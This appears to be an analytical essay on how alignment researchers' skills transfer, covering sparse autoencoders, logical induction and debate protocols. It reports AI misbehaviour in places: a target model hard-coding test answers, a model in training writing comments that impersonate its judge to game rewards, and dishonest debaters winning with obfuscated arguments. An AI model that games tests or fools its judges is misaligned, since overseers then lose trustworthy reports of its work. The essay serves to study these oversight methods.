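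Across all the models, SAEs helped the agent little. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many openings for the target model to continue. The agent was also poor at using SAE output. One target model cheated at programming by hard-coding the expected test answers. An SAE surfaced latents about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger agent or an SAE specialist might have learned more from the same evidence.

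Results on steering are also mixed. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that inserted Chinese into an English answer. The team found a very active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a broader comparison of methods for controlling which language a model writes in. A simple vector made from the raw activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using an SAE scored 42.3. The methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

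Many groups still train SAEs, and interest in them has continued since Google DeepMind's decision, even within that company. Alibaba's team released SAEs for every layer of seven models in 2026 and used them during training to reduce faults such as unwanted language mixing. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses both public SAEs and some that its researchers trained.

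However, people who want SAEs may not need specialists to train them. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs trained with a public library's default settings, with only the choice of layers tailored to the model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* describes modifying existing SAEs on a single consumer graphics card. A beginner can now download an SAE or train a usable one, so specialists probably keep an advantage only in work on very large models and new designs, where few employers are hiring (a thin market, in Lazear's terms).

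### What SAE specialists did next

Several people who did well-known work on SAEs have since published on other subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues cite most of the later papers below, and Nanda described Cunningham's work in his interview.

| Researcher | Work on SAEs | Later work | Skill still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | Lead author of an early study of SAEs in language models (2023) | Probes that detect dangerous requests, at Anthropic | Handling activations, training classifiers |
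| Trenton Bricken | Lead author of Anthropic's first major SAE study (2023) | AI agents that audit models (2025) | Judging evidence about a model |
| Arthur Conmy | Gated SAEs at Google DeepMind (2024) | *AuditBench*, at Anthropic (2026) | Judging latents, comparing tools |
| Adam Karvonen | Lead author of a benchmark for SAEs (2025) | Activation oracles (2026) | Handling activations, testing descriptions |
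| Connor Kissane | SAEs for a model's attention layers (2024) | Tests for models that underperform on purpose (2025) | Experiment design |
| Senthooran Rajamanoharan | Gated SAEs at Google DeepMind (2024) | Models that become misaligned after narrow training (2025) | Training models, experiment design |

The last column is inferred from the papers' subjects, since an author list doesn't show who did which part. None of the later projects was mainly about training SAEs, but most involved looking inside models or testing ways of doing so.

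Work on activation oracles is the closest to training sparse autoencoders. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Subhash Kantamneni, joint first author of the SAE probing study, worked on them with Karvonen. Building one still involves collecting activations, training a model on them and checking whether its descriptions are true, but not reviving dead latents or choosing how many latents should be active.

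*AuditBench* used SAEs from the company Goodfire, so nobody on the project had to train one, but filtering their output still used another part of the skill. The raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers had to develop several stages of filtering. One stage used a language model to check whether the latents active at each token had a common theme. Conmy and Aidan Ewart, who had co-written Cunningham's 2023 study, would have known what uninformative latents look like, although a capable newcomer might have built the same filter after some trial and error.

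These cases show that prominent SAE specialists could find other alignment research to do, but they leave out anyone who stopped publishing, so they don't show how much skill was lost. These researchers also had strong reputations and well-connected colleagues, which may have helped them as much as their skills did. Some moved on before Google DeepMind's announcement or for unrelated reasons, so they may not have been responding to a fall in demand.

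A better study would start with everyone who published on SAEs in 2023 and 2024, including junior authors who have since stopped publishing. It would compare them with interpretability researchers who had similar records but worked on methods that kept their support, and would track both groups' jobs and research before and after early 2025. Hill and colleagues made this kind of comparison with scientists affected by retractions. If the SAE researchers left alignment more often or took much longer to publish useful work, that would suggest a real loss, although a shortage of jobs could explain part of it.

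An experiment could measure how well skills transfer, separately from the effects of the job market. Former SAE specialists, equally experienced engineers who had never trained an SAE, and people who already work on activation oracles would each try to build an oracle for an unfamiliar model. The specialists' lead over the engineers would show how much their SAE experience helped, and the gap between the specialists and the oracle builders would show how much the specialists still had to learn. Repeating the test after three months would show how quickly they caught up.

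## Logical induction

Logical induction is pure mathematics, so its specialists have fewer obvious agendas to move to than people who train sparse autoencoders, who practise engineering that most experimental agendas need. The institute that developed the theory closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and what happened to the specialists is close to a natural experiment in how well their skills carry over.

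### The problem

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can be unsure what it is, even though they could work it out without learning anything more about the outside world. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this logical uncertainty. They contrast it with empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how an unseen coin landed, which more thinking cannot resolve.

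Probability theory handles the coin well but doesn't allow any doubt about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In formal logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. Some researchers had suggested relaxing the rule until someone proves the implication, but a reasoner would still not know what probability to use in the meantime.

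It was also unclear what would count as a solution. Philosophers and mathematicians had mostly listed properties that a good reasoner should have, such as being well calibrated and not being certain without proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve such properties in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They designed their solution so that a computer can calculate its probabilities and nobody can, in practice, reliably win money by betting against them. They then proved that the other ten properties follow from these two.

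The second property is based on the classical argument for the rules of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't can also offer such bets, so only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics would be completely safe. Garrabrant and his co-authors weaken the requirement to safety against betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

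### Prices and traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 40% must buy or sell shares in it at 40 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

A trader is a strategy for placing orders based on the prices so far. It must be efficiently computable, so the time needed to work out the strategy for day n can grow like n² or n³, for example, but not like 2ⁿ. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a set of daily prices that no efficiently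 computable trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day with no risk.

The lower limit is essential because, without a limit on losses, a gambler could count as exploiting the market just by being reckless. For example, a gambler might pay 50 cents each day for a share in a new statement that nobody can ever prove or disprove. The gains grow without limit if all the statements are true, but so do the losses if they are all false.

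The definition also forces prices to settle. Suppose a statement's price keeps falling to 0.4 and rising to 0.6. A trader can buy one share at 0.4, sell it at 0.6, and wait for the next fall. Each round earns 0.2, so the total after k rounds is

gain = k × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2k

After 500 rounds the trader has made $100, and it never risked more than the 40 cents it paid for the first share. This strategy is easy to compute, so a logical inductor's price can't keep swinging like this. The same argument applies to any gap, however small, so every price must approach some limit.

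The price of a statement converges to $1 if the statement can be proved, to $0 if it can be disproved, and to a value strictly in between if it can be neither proved nor disproved. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor learns patterns, because an efficient trader can profit from any pattern it can spot until prices reflect that pattern. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

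### How the algorithm sets prices

Traders respond to prices, but the algorithm has to choose prices that take the traders' orders into account. This circularity can be harder to resolve when a statement refers to its own price. For example, "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 60 cents, so they should sell it. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price will be consistent with its orders.

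Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. For the same reason, the full proof in the earlier example needs a trader that buys and sells gradually instead of acting at exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

To set many prices at once, they define a rule for adjusting them:

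new price = max(0, min(1, old price + order))

The order is positive when the trader buys and negative when it sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. For example, if there is only one statement and the trader's order is 0.7 minus the price, the rule moves any price to 0.7, where the trader stops trading. If the order is 1.5 minus the price, the rule moves the price to 1. The trader still buys half a share at that price, but it pays $1 per share, and a share can't be worth more than $1. So the trader can't profit at the unchanged prices.

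The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain never exceeds $1. To limit the gains of all traders, the algorithm gives each one a budget and combines them into one large trader, including more of them each day. It then sets prices that limit the combined trader's gains in the same way.

Garrabrant and his co-authors call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm wastes computing power and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities. A specialist in logical induction therefore can't offer the algorithm to another employer as a tool, but can offer the ability to do this kind of mathematics.

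### The parts of the skill

| Part | Use in logical induction | Other agendas that use it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Defining efficient traders, handling statements about programs | Heuristic arguments, theory of debate | Partly portable |
| Probability | Showing that prices behave like probabilities | Heuristic arguments, evaluations, control | Portable |
| Fixed-point arguments | Proving that suitable prices exist | Theory of debate, other agent foundations work | Partly portable |
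| Proof writing | Deriving each property from the criterion | Heuristic arguments, theory of debate | Partly portable |
| Turning a vague question into a definition | Replacing "good reasoning" with a criterion | All of them | Portable |
| Machinery of traders | Turning a fault in the prices into a profitable strategy | Hardly any outside agent foundations | Agenda-bound |

These classifications are judgements. The easiest to defend is that probability carries over, because anyone who estimates how often a model misbehaves needs it. Fixed-point arguments are useful in fewer agendas. They are a standard way to show that a game has an equilibrium, so they are relevant to debate and other agendas that treat two AI systems as players.

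Proof writing carries over between theoretical agendas, but evaluations teams rarely need theorems. It is the clearest example of a skill that is general in principle but that few alignment teams need, like the theorist's skill in the invented example.

The most widely useful skill is turning vague questions into definitions. An evaluator who wants to measure whether a model deceives people has to define deception so that it excludes honest mistakes, much as the limit on losses in logical induction excludes reckless gamblers. But a theorist tests a definition by trying to derive the right consequences and looking for counterexamples, while an evaluator applies it to real transcripts and may find that two people label the same answer differently. A theorist who moved to evaluations would have to learn to distrust definitions that seem sound but haven't been tested on transcripts.

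Working with traders requires knowing which strategies can be continuous and how to stop a trader from overspending without spoiling a good strategy. The style of argument is more general, and a specialist in traders would find it familiar in cryptography, where researchers also prove results by showing that a failure would let some efficient opponent win.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on a problem close enough to logical induction to test this division. At least one person has worked on both problems. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) cites his 2014 work on the problem it addresses.

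In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study heuristic arguments, which give a reason to expect a mathematical quantity to have a certain value without proving it. Their main principle is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related. They list properties that a good estimator should have, show that no existing candidate has all of them, and ask whether any estimator could use the principle sensibly without accepting spurious arguments. Garrabrant and colleagues also started from a list of desirable properties, but found a criterion that implied all of them.

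Researchers on both projects also look for some of the same properties. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a logical inductor's current estimate of a quantity approaches what it currently expects its later estimate to be. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) seeks a related law for ARC's estimators. The paper describes work by the mathematician Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier attempt to formalise heuristic estimation, so the resemblance to logical induction may come more from similar problems than from direct borrowing.

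In 2025 ARC gave itself a more concrete goal. It wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

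It would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see this by testing the network. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, using about three million inputs in total.

ARC turned this hope into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for every kind of network there is an estimator that, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, does at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time. If that time would allow N samples, the estimator has to satisfy

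squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

ARC's researchers noticed that, under their first definition, the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. They fixed this by requiring the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers. Anyone who had worked on the logical induction criterion would have had practice at finding such loopholes.

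They would find another part of ARC's work harder to pick up. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose there is a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Most people would guess that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to give similar outputs. ARC's researchers say their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide the research without a definition. A newcomer would have to learn those opinions from them, which fits the view that expertise stays with its subject.

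The best-developed result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that never runs the network. It represents the numbers in each layer by their cumulants, which are quantities such as the mean and variance that describe a distribution. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, it calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before until it reaches the output. For a network of width n, sampling takes n times as long to reach the same accuracy. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

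ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems, including ones about random logical formulas. Its algorithms alternate between calculating one step exactly and simplifying the result to keep the calculation manageable.

None of this has yet worked on the kinds of networks people use. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers compare their result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expect the next step to be much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a trained model with just 432 parameters, for which matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough.

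This work clearly uses probability, proof and careful definition, and it also uses some theory of computation. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, to think about structure in networks. It also explains subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, which is very close to the idea behind logical induction. So even some specialised concepts carry over. The traders used in logical induction apparently do not, since calculating cumulants layer by layer involves no market.

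However, people without a background in logical induction can also do this work. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visit at the invitation of Mike Winer, a physics postdoc. ARC names Winer and Christiano among the researchers on the 2026 result, but none of the five people who wrote *Logical Induction*. ARC also gives problems to academics who each know a particular kind of function well. A logical induction specialist would probably be a good candidate for such work, but so would many mathematicians and physicists.

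ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. If enough former agent foundations theorists entered, comparing their results with those of other mathematicians would measure their skill separately from their success at finding jobs.

### After MIRI closed its team

Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *Logical Induction*. MIRI had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved towards more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By 2024 it doubted that anyone would solve the technical alignment problem in time. It closed its Agent Foundations team and made policy and communications its main work, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

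The closure is a better test of which skills carry over than most career changes, because the researchers did not choose it. But it was related to their work, since MIRI thought that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress. There is also no comparison group of similar theorists whose employer kept them on.

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Discussions before the closure, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had started asking for donations online, but a commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level available to make up a salary.

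Several people inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to keep doing roughly the same research, and he expected to do so. His main question was when an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. He thinks the main obstacle is trust, because the agent has to rely on a successor whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. Logical induction bears directly on this problem, since Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs, except in certain paradoxical cases. Some of Demski's most specialised knowledge was therefore still useful.

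By January 2026 Abram Demski was in a better position. In *Understanding trust project update*, he reports that grants and donations had funded his research for 2025 and would fund it for 2026, and that he was looking for money for 2027. He had published two papers on trust and supervised four people, two of whom became co-authors of the first paper. MATS's *Abram Demski* lists him as an independent researcher, and he planned to mentor for the programme that summer. He had also written up ideas closer to machine learning, and someone else was interested in testing them experimentally, which would let him contribute to experimental work without first becoming an engineer.

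He didn't move to another agenda, so his case is little evidence of whether his skills would lose value in one. He could still produce research in the same agenda without his former employer, although he had drafted the first of the two papers by 2024.

The months Demski spent looking for money are better evidence of a shortage of employers. ARC, perhaps the closest match for his skills, had sought people with a theoretical background but paused hiring in January 2024. It was hiring again when it announced its 2025 results, too late to help Demski, who lost his job in mid-2024. Agent foundations had few other employers. In effect, he replaced one employer with several smaller funders, whom he has to persuade again every year or two.

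MIRI's finances show how an employer can stop seeking a skill even when it has money to hire. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, including matched donations, which MIRI calls its strongest fundraiser result ever. Together with other gifts, this roughly tripled MIRI's reserves and made it more confident about hiring. But in Lazear's terms, MIRI had changed the weights it places on different skills, so having more money would not necessarily lead it to hire more theorists.

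Demski also chose to stay with the subject, and people advised him against changing. They may have thought his skills would be worth less elsewhere, which would suggest that those skills are tied to one agenda. But they may instead have thought that the research was important and that few others would do it. Demski mentions looking for jobs but doesn't say which ones, so we can't tell whether he turned down a position in another agenda.

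There is also very little evidence. MIRI's team was small, and Demski has described what came next in unusual detail. Judging by his advice to newcomers, his colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, still values what he learned, but that doesn't show whether anyone would employ him for it. Demski was also well known, partly through *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to agent foundations that he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. Donors who had read his work for years had a reason to support him. A junior theorist with similar training but without such a readership might have had to leave the subject within months.

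## Designing debate protocols

Paul Christiano, who worked on logical uncertainty before he founded ARC, also helped invent debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning.

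"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each move narrows the dispute until it depends on a fact the judge can check, so neither system has to list everything there is to say about the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali beats Alaska. The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

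### One check out of a million

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as a mathematical example, and a small version shows how much work a debate can save the judge. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. At least one figure must then be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime. Bob's 20 choices could have led to any of

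2²⁰ = 1,048,576

endings, but the judge checks only one.

For that check to settle the question, Bob has to choose a half with a false count every time. If he once chooses a half that Alice counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. Optimal play means that both debaters make the best possible move at every point, considering everything that could follow. If Alice's first claim is true, no choices by Bob can beat her, and if it is false, he always has a choice that still lets him win, but he has to be able to find it. If he guesses, and Alice keeps her error in one half each time, his chance of reaching the error is about one in a million.

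Irving and his co-authors prove a general version. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such an algorithm can solve only fairly easy problems by itself. As the judge of a long enough debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though the computer may need an enormous amount of time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one example. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so the researchers call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve as much.

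### A flaw and its repair

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of the protocol with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit what came later.

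The researchers had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater spreads an argument over so many steps that neither side can find the error, although both know there is one. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports their answer. After doing this many times, they have either arrived at a claim that happens to be true or collected enough false assumptions to defend a false one.

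A simple example of an obfuscated argument involves RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but is too hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But identifying the false one every time would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. They were more worried by the physics questions in their tests, where they could not tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can always say that they must contain a mistake somewhere.

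*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol that guarantees the honest side can win with limited computing, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version people can follow is far too long to produce.

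*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the narrowing and changes Bob's job. Alice, now called the prover, splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim again. Human judgement settles the final subclaim. Alice scores higher the further Bob's probabilities are from the later evidence, but only if she correctly predicted the direction of his error.

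Suppose Alice splits a false answer into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had one chance in ten of choosing the false one. Now he can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by at most 0.01, so she gains very little by hiding the error from both of them.

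#### What the proof assumes and shows

The proof covers questions whose answers, whether yes or no, have a proof that people could check step by step, and it treats human judgement of the smallest steps as correct. It also requires an honest prover who can answer every subclaim in her own argument. The last assumption is stability. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

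where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. If a conclusion needs all five of its subclaims, ρ is 5. If all five are true but any three would be enough, ρ is only 5/3, because three have to fail together.

With these assumptions, an honest prover can count on a minimum average payoff on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does:

honest prover's payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels in the argument. The other half of the theorem concerns any prover, honest or not. For each one, there is an estimator who needs somewhat more computing than she does and ensures that

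prover's average payoff ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η (eta) is an error margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing. This half doesn't need stability, so the protocol may reject a fragile argument that is correct, but it doesn't reward obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the prover has to commit to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as possible, the prover does best by answering almost every question correctly.

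The guarantee can require a lot of computing. In an argument with five levels, the minimum payoff is about 1/21 when ρ is 5/3 and 1/15,625 when ρ is 5. The error margin has to be smaller than the payoff, and the bound on the estimator's computing grows with the square of the precision required, so the bound is about 530,000 times higher for the more fragile argument, where ρ is 5. The bound also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

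The first version of the proof had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. University researchers Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. Complexity theorists had studied arguments between competing provers long before anyone applied them to AI, so much of the skill needed to check such a proof exists outside alignment.

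A safe equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that debate theory has ignored how a model learns to give the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can mislead the judge by framing true evidence strategically. Barnes and Christiano had already encountered a similar problem, and responded by letting debaters argue about whether a set of true claims had a misleading implication. A theorist who knew about their work would be better prepared to address the new problem.

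### What happens with real judges

The first debate experiment, by Irving and his co-authors, was fully automated. The judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. Later experiments used reading comprehension, and their results depended on what the judge could see. Short debates didn't help judges, but debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters also improved judgements.

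*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports a larger test, in which 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, where a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

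This result is encouraging, although 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and the consultancy group had less room to improve because it started higher. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges through weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

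Results with AI judges were mixed. When no one tried to give the judges false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The gains below are relative to consultancy, using a score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

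| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this as a rule, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal acknowledge. The June 2026 update of their paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added a test on mathematics and restated the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

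#### Training the debaters

Training models to debate is harder than asking existing ones to do it, because models in training learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model to solve maths problems as Alice and criticise the solutions as Bob. A weaker Gemini model then judged each of Alice's final answers eight times. If it sided with her six times, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. For comparison, the team also trained Alice without Bob.

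Without a critic, Alice learned tricks such as writing comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in almost all her solutions by 60% of the way through training, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% when the team trained the model on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

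(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, since on questions without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

This worked only after the team adjusted the game. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The team limited critiques to 150 words and lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and his co-authors expect such exploitation unless designers restrict the players.

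They also found that letting Alice reply to Bob helped when they made the judge weaker. In Elasky's experiments, which used untrained debaters, replies made no measurable difference. The two studies differ in many ways, but a designer evidently can't assume that a rule will have the same effect once training begins. It's also not yet clear whether debate training works on questions that, unlike maths problems, have no answer to check against.

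### The parts of the skill

| Part | Use in debate | Other work that uses it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Proving what a limited judge can settle | Heuristic arguments | Partly portable |
| Equilibrium analysis | Finding out whether honesty is the best strategy | Agent foundations | Partly portable |
| Studies with human judges | Testing whether a protocol helps people | Interpretability, in tests of human auditors | Portable |
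| Reinforcement learning with two players | Training debaters while keeping the game balanced | Prover-verifier games | Partly portable |
| Knowledge of past protocol failures | Recognising a flaw before building on it | None found outside scalable oversight | Agenda-bound |

Resolution, a new alignment theory non-profit, supports the first two rows of the table. It notes that research on heuristic arguments has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, and it lists agent foundations under game theory. However, few employers outside these theoretical agendas want skills in complexity theory or game theory.

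Someone who has tested debate on people knows how to recruit participants, record their beliefs beforehand, and stop one trial from influencing the next. This skill in experiment design carries over to work such as Anthropic's experiment in which teams searched for a model's hidden goal, which needed similar precautions.

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a smaller model can check, so they raise some of the same problems as debate training. Much of what engineers learn from designing debate protocols is also useful wherever a model's reward comes from another model. For example, an engineer who has seen rewards rise while accuracy falls will know to measure both. Knowing how many words to allow a critic is much less useful elsewhere.

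Debate and logical induction both draw on theoretical computer science. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to choose probabilities that the prover can't profit from, much as a logical inductor has to set prices that no trader can exploit. Debate research also teaches experimental skills, such as running studies with people and training models, which many more alignment teams can use than can use the theory.

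One researcher may not learn all five parts. Jonah Brown-Cohen co-authored both the prover-estimator proof and Google DeepMind's training experiment, but most of his co-authors worked on only one. A debate theorist who has never trained a model may be in much the same position as a logical induction specialist whose agenda has closed.

### Moves into and out of debate

Geoffrey Irving has kept working on debate through several changes of employer. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he worked on automated theorem proving at Google Brain, then led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes his next job, at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, as his first in government. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in June 2026, he was chief scientist of Resolution, which he had co-founded. He co-wrote debate papers in 2018, 2023, 2025 and 2026. His career is good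 evidence that several employers have wanted this expertise, but weaker evidence that it is useful in other agendas.

Some people who worked on debate later changed agendas. Christiano moved to heuristic arguments at ARC, and Mark Xu, who took part in many of the test debates, co-wrote ARC's 2022 paper on them. Beth Barnes was working on debate at OpenAI when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her, and later founded METR, which evaluates what AI models can do. Her experience of finding loopholes in debate rules was probably useful there, because evaluators also have to look for ways a model could pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. However, she may have learned much of what she needed after the move.

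People have also come to debate research from other agendas. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who helped develop gated sparse autoencoders, co-authored the paper on Google DeepMind's debate training experiment, although he didn't have to change employers to do so.

None of these people is known to have moved because debate research closed, and most had strong reputations, as the SAE specialists did. Resolution has recruited Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, but it doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring.

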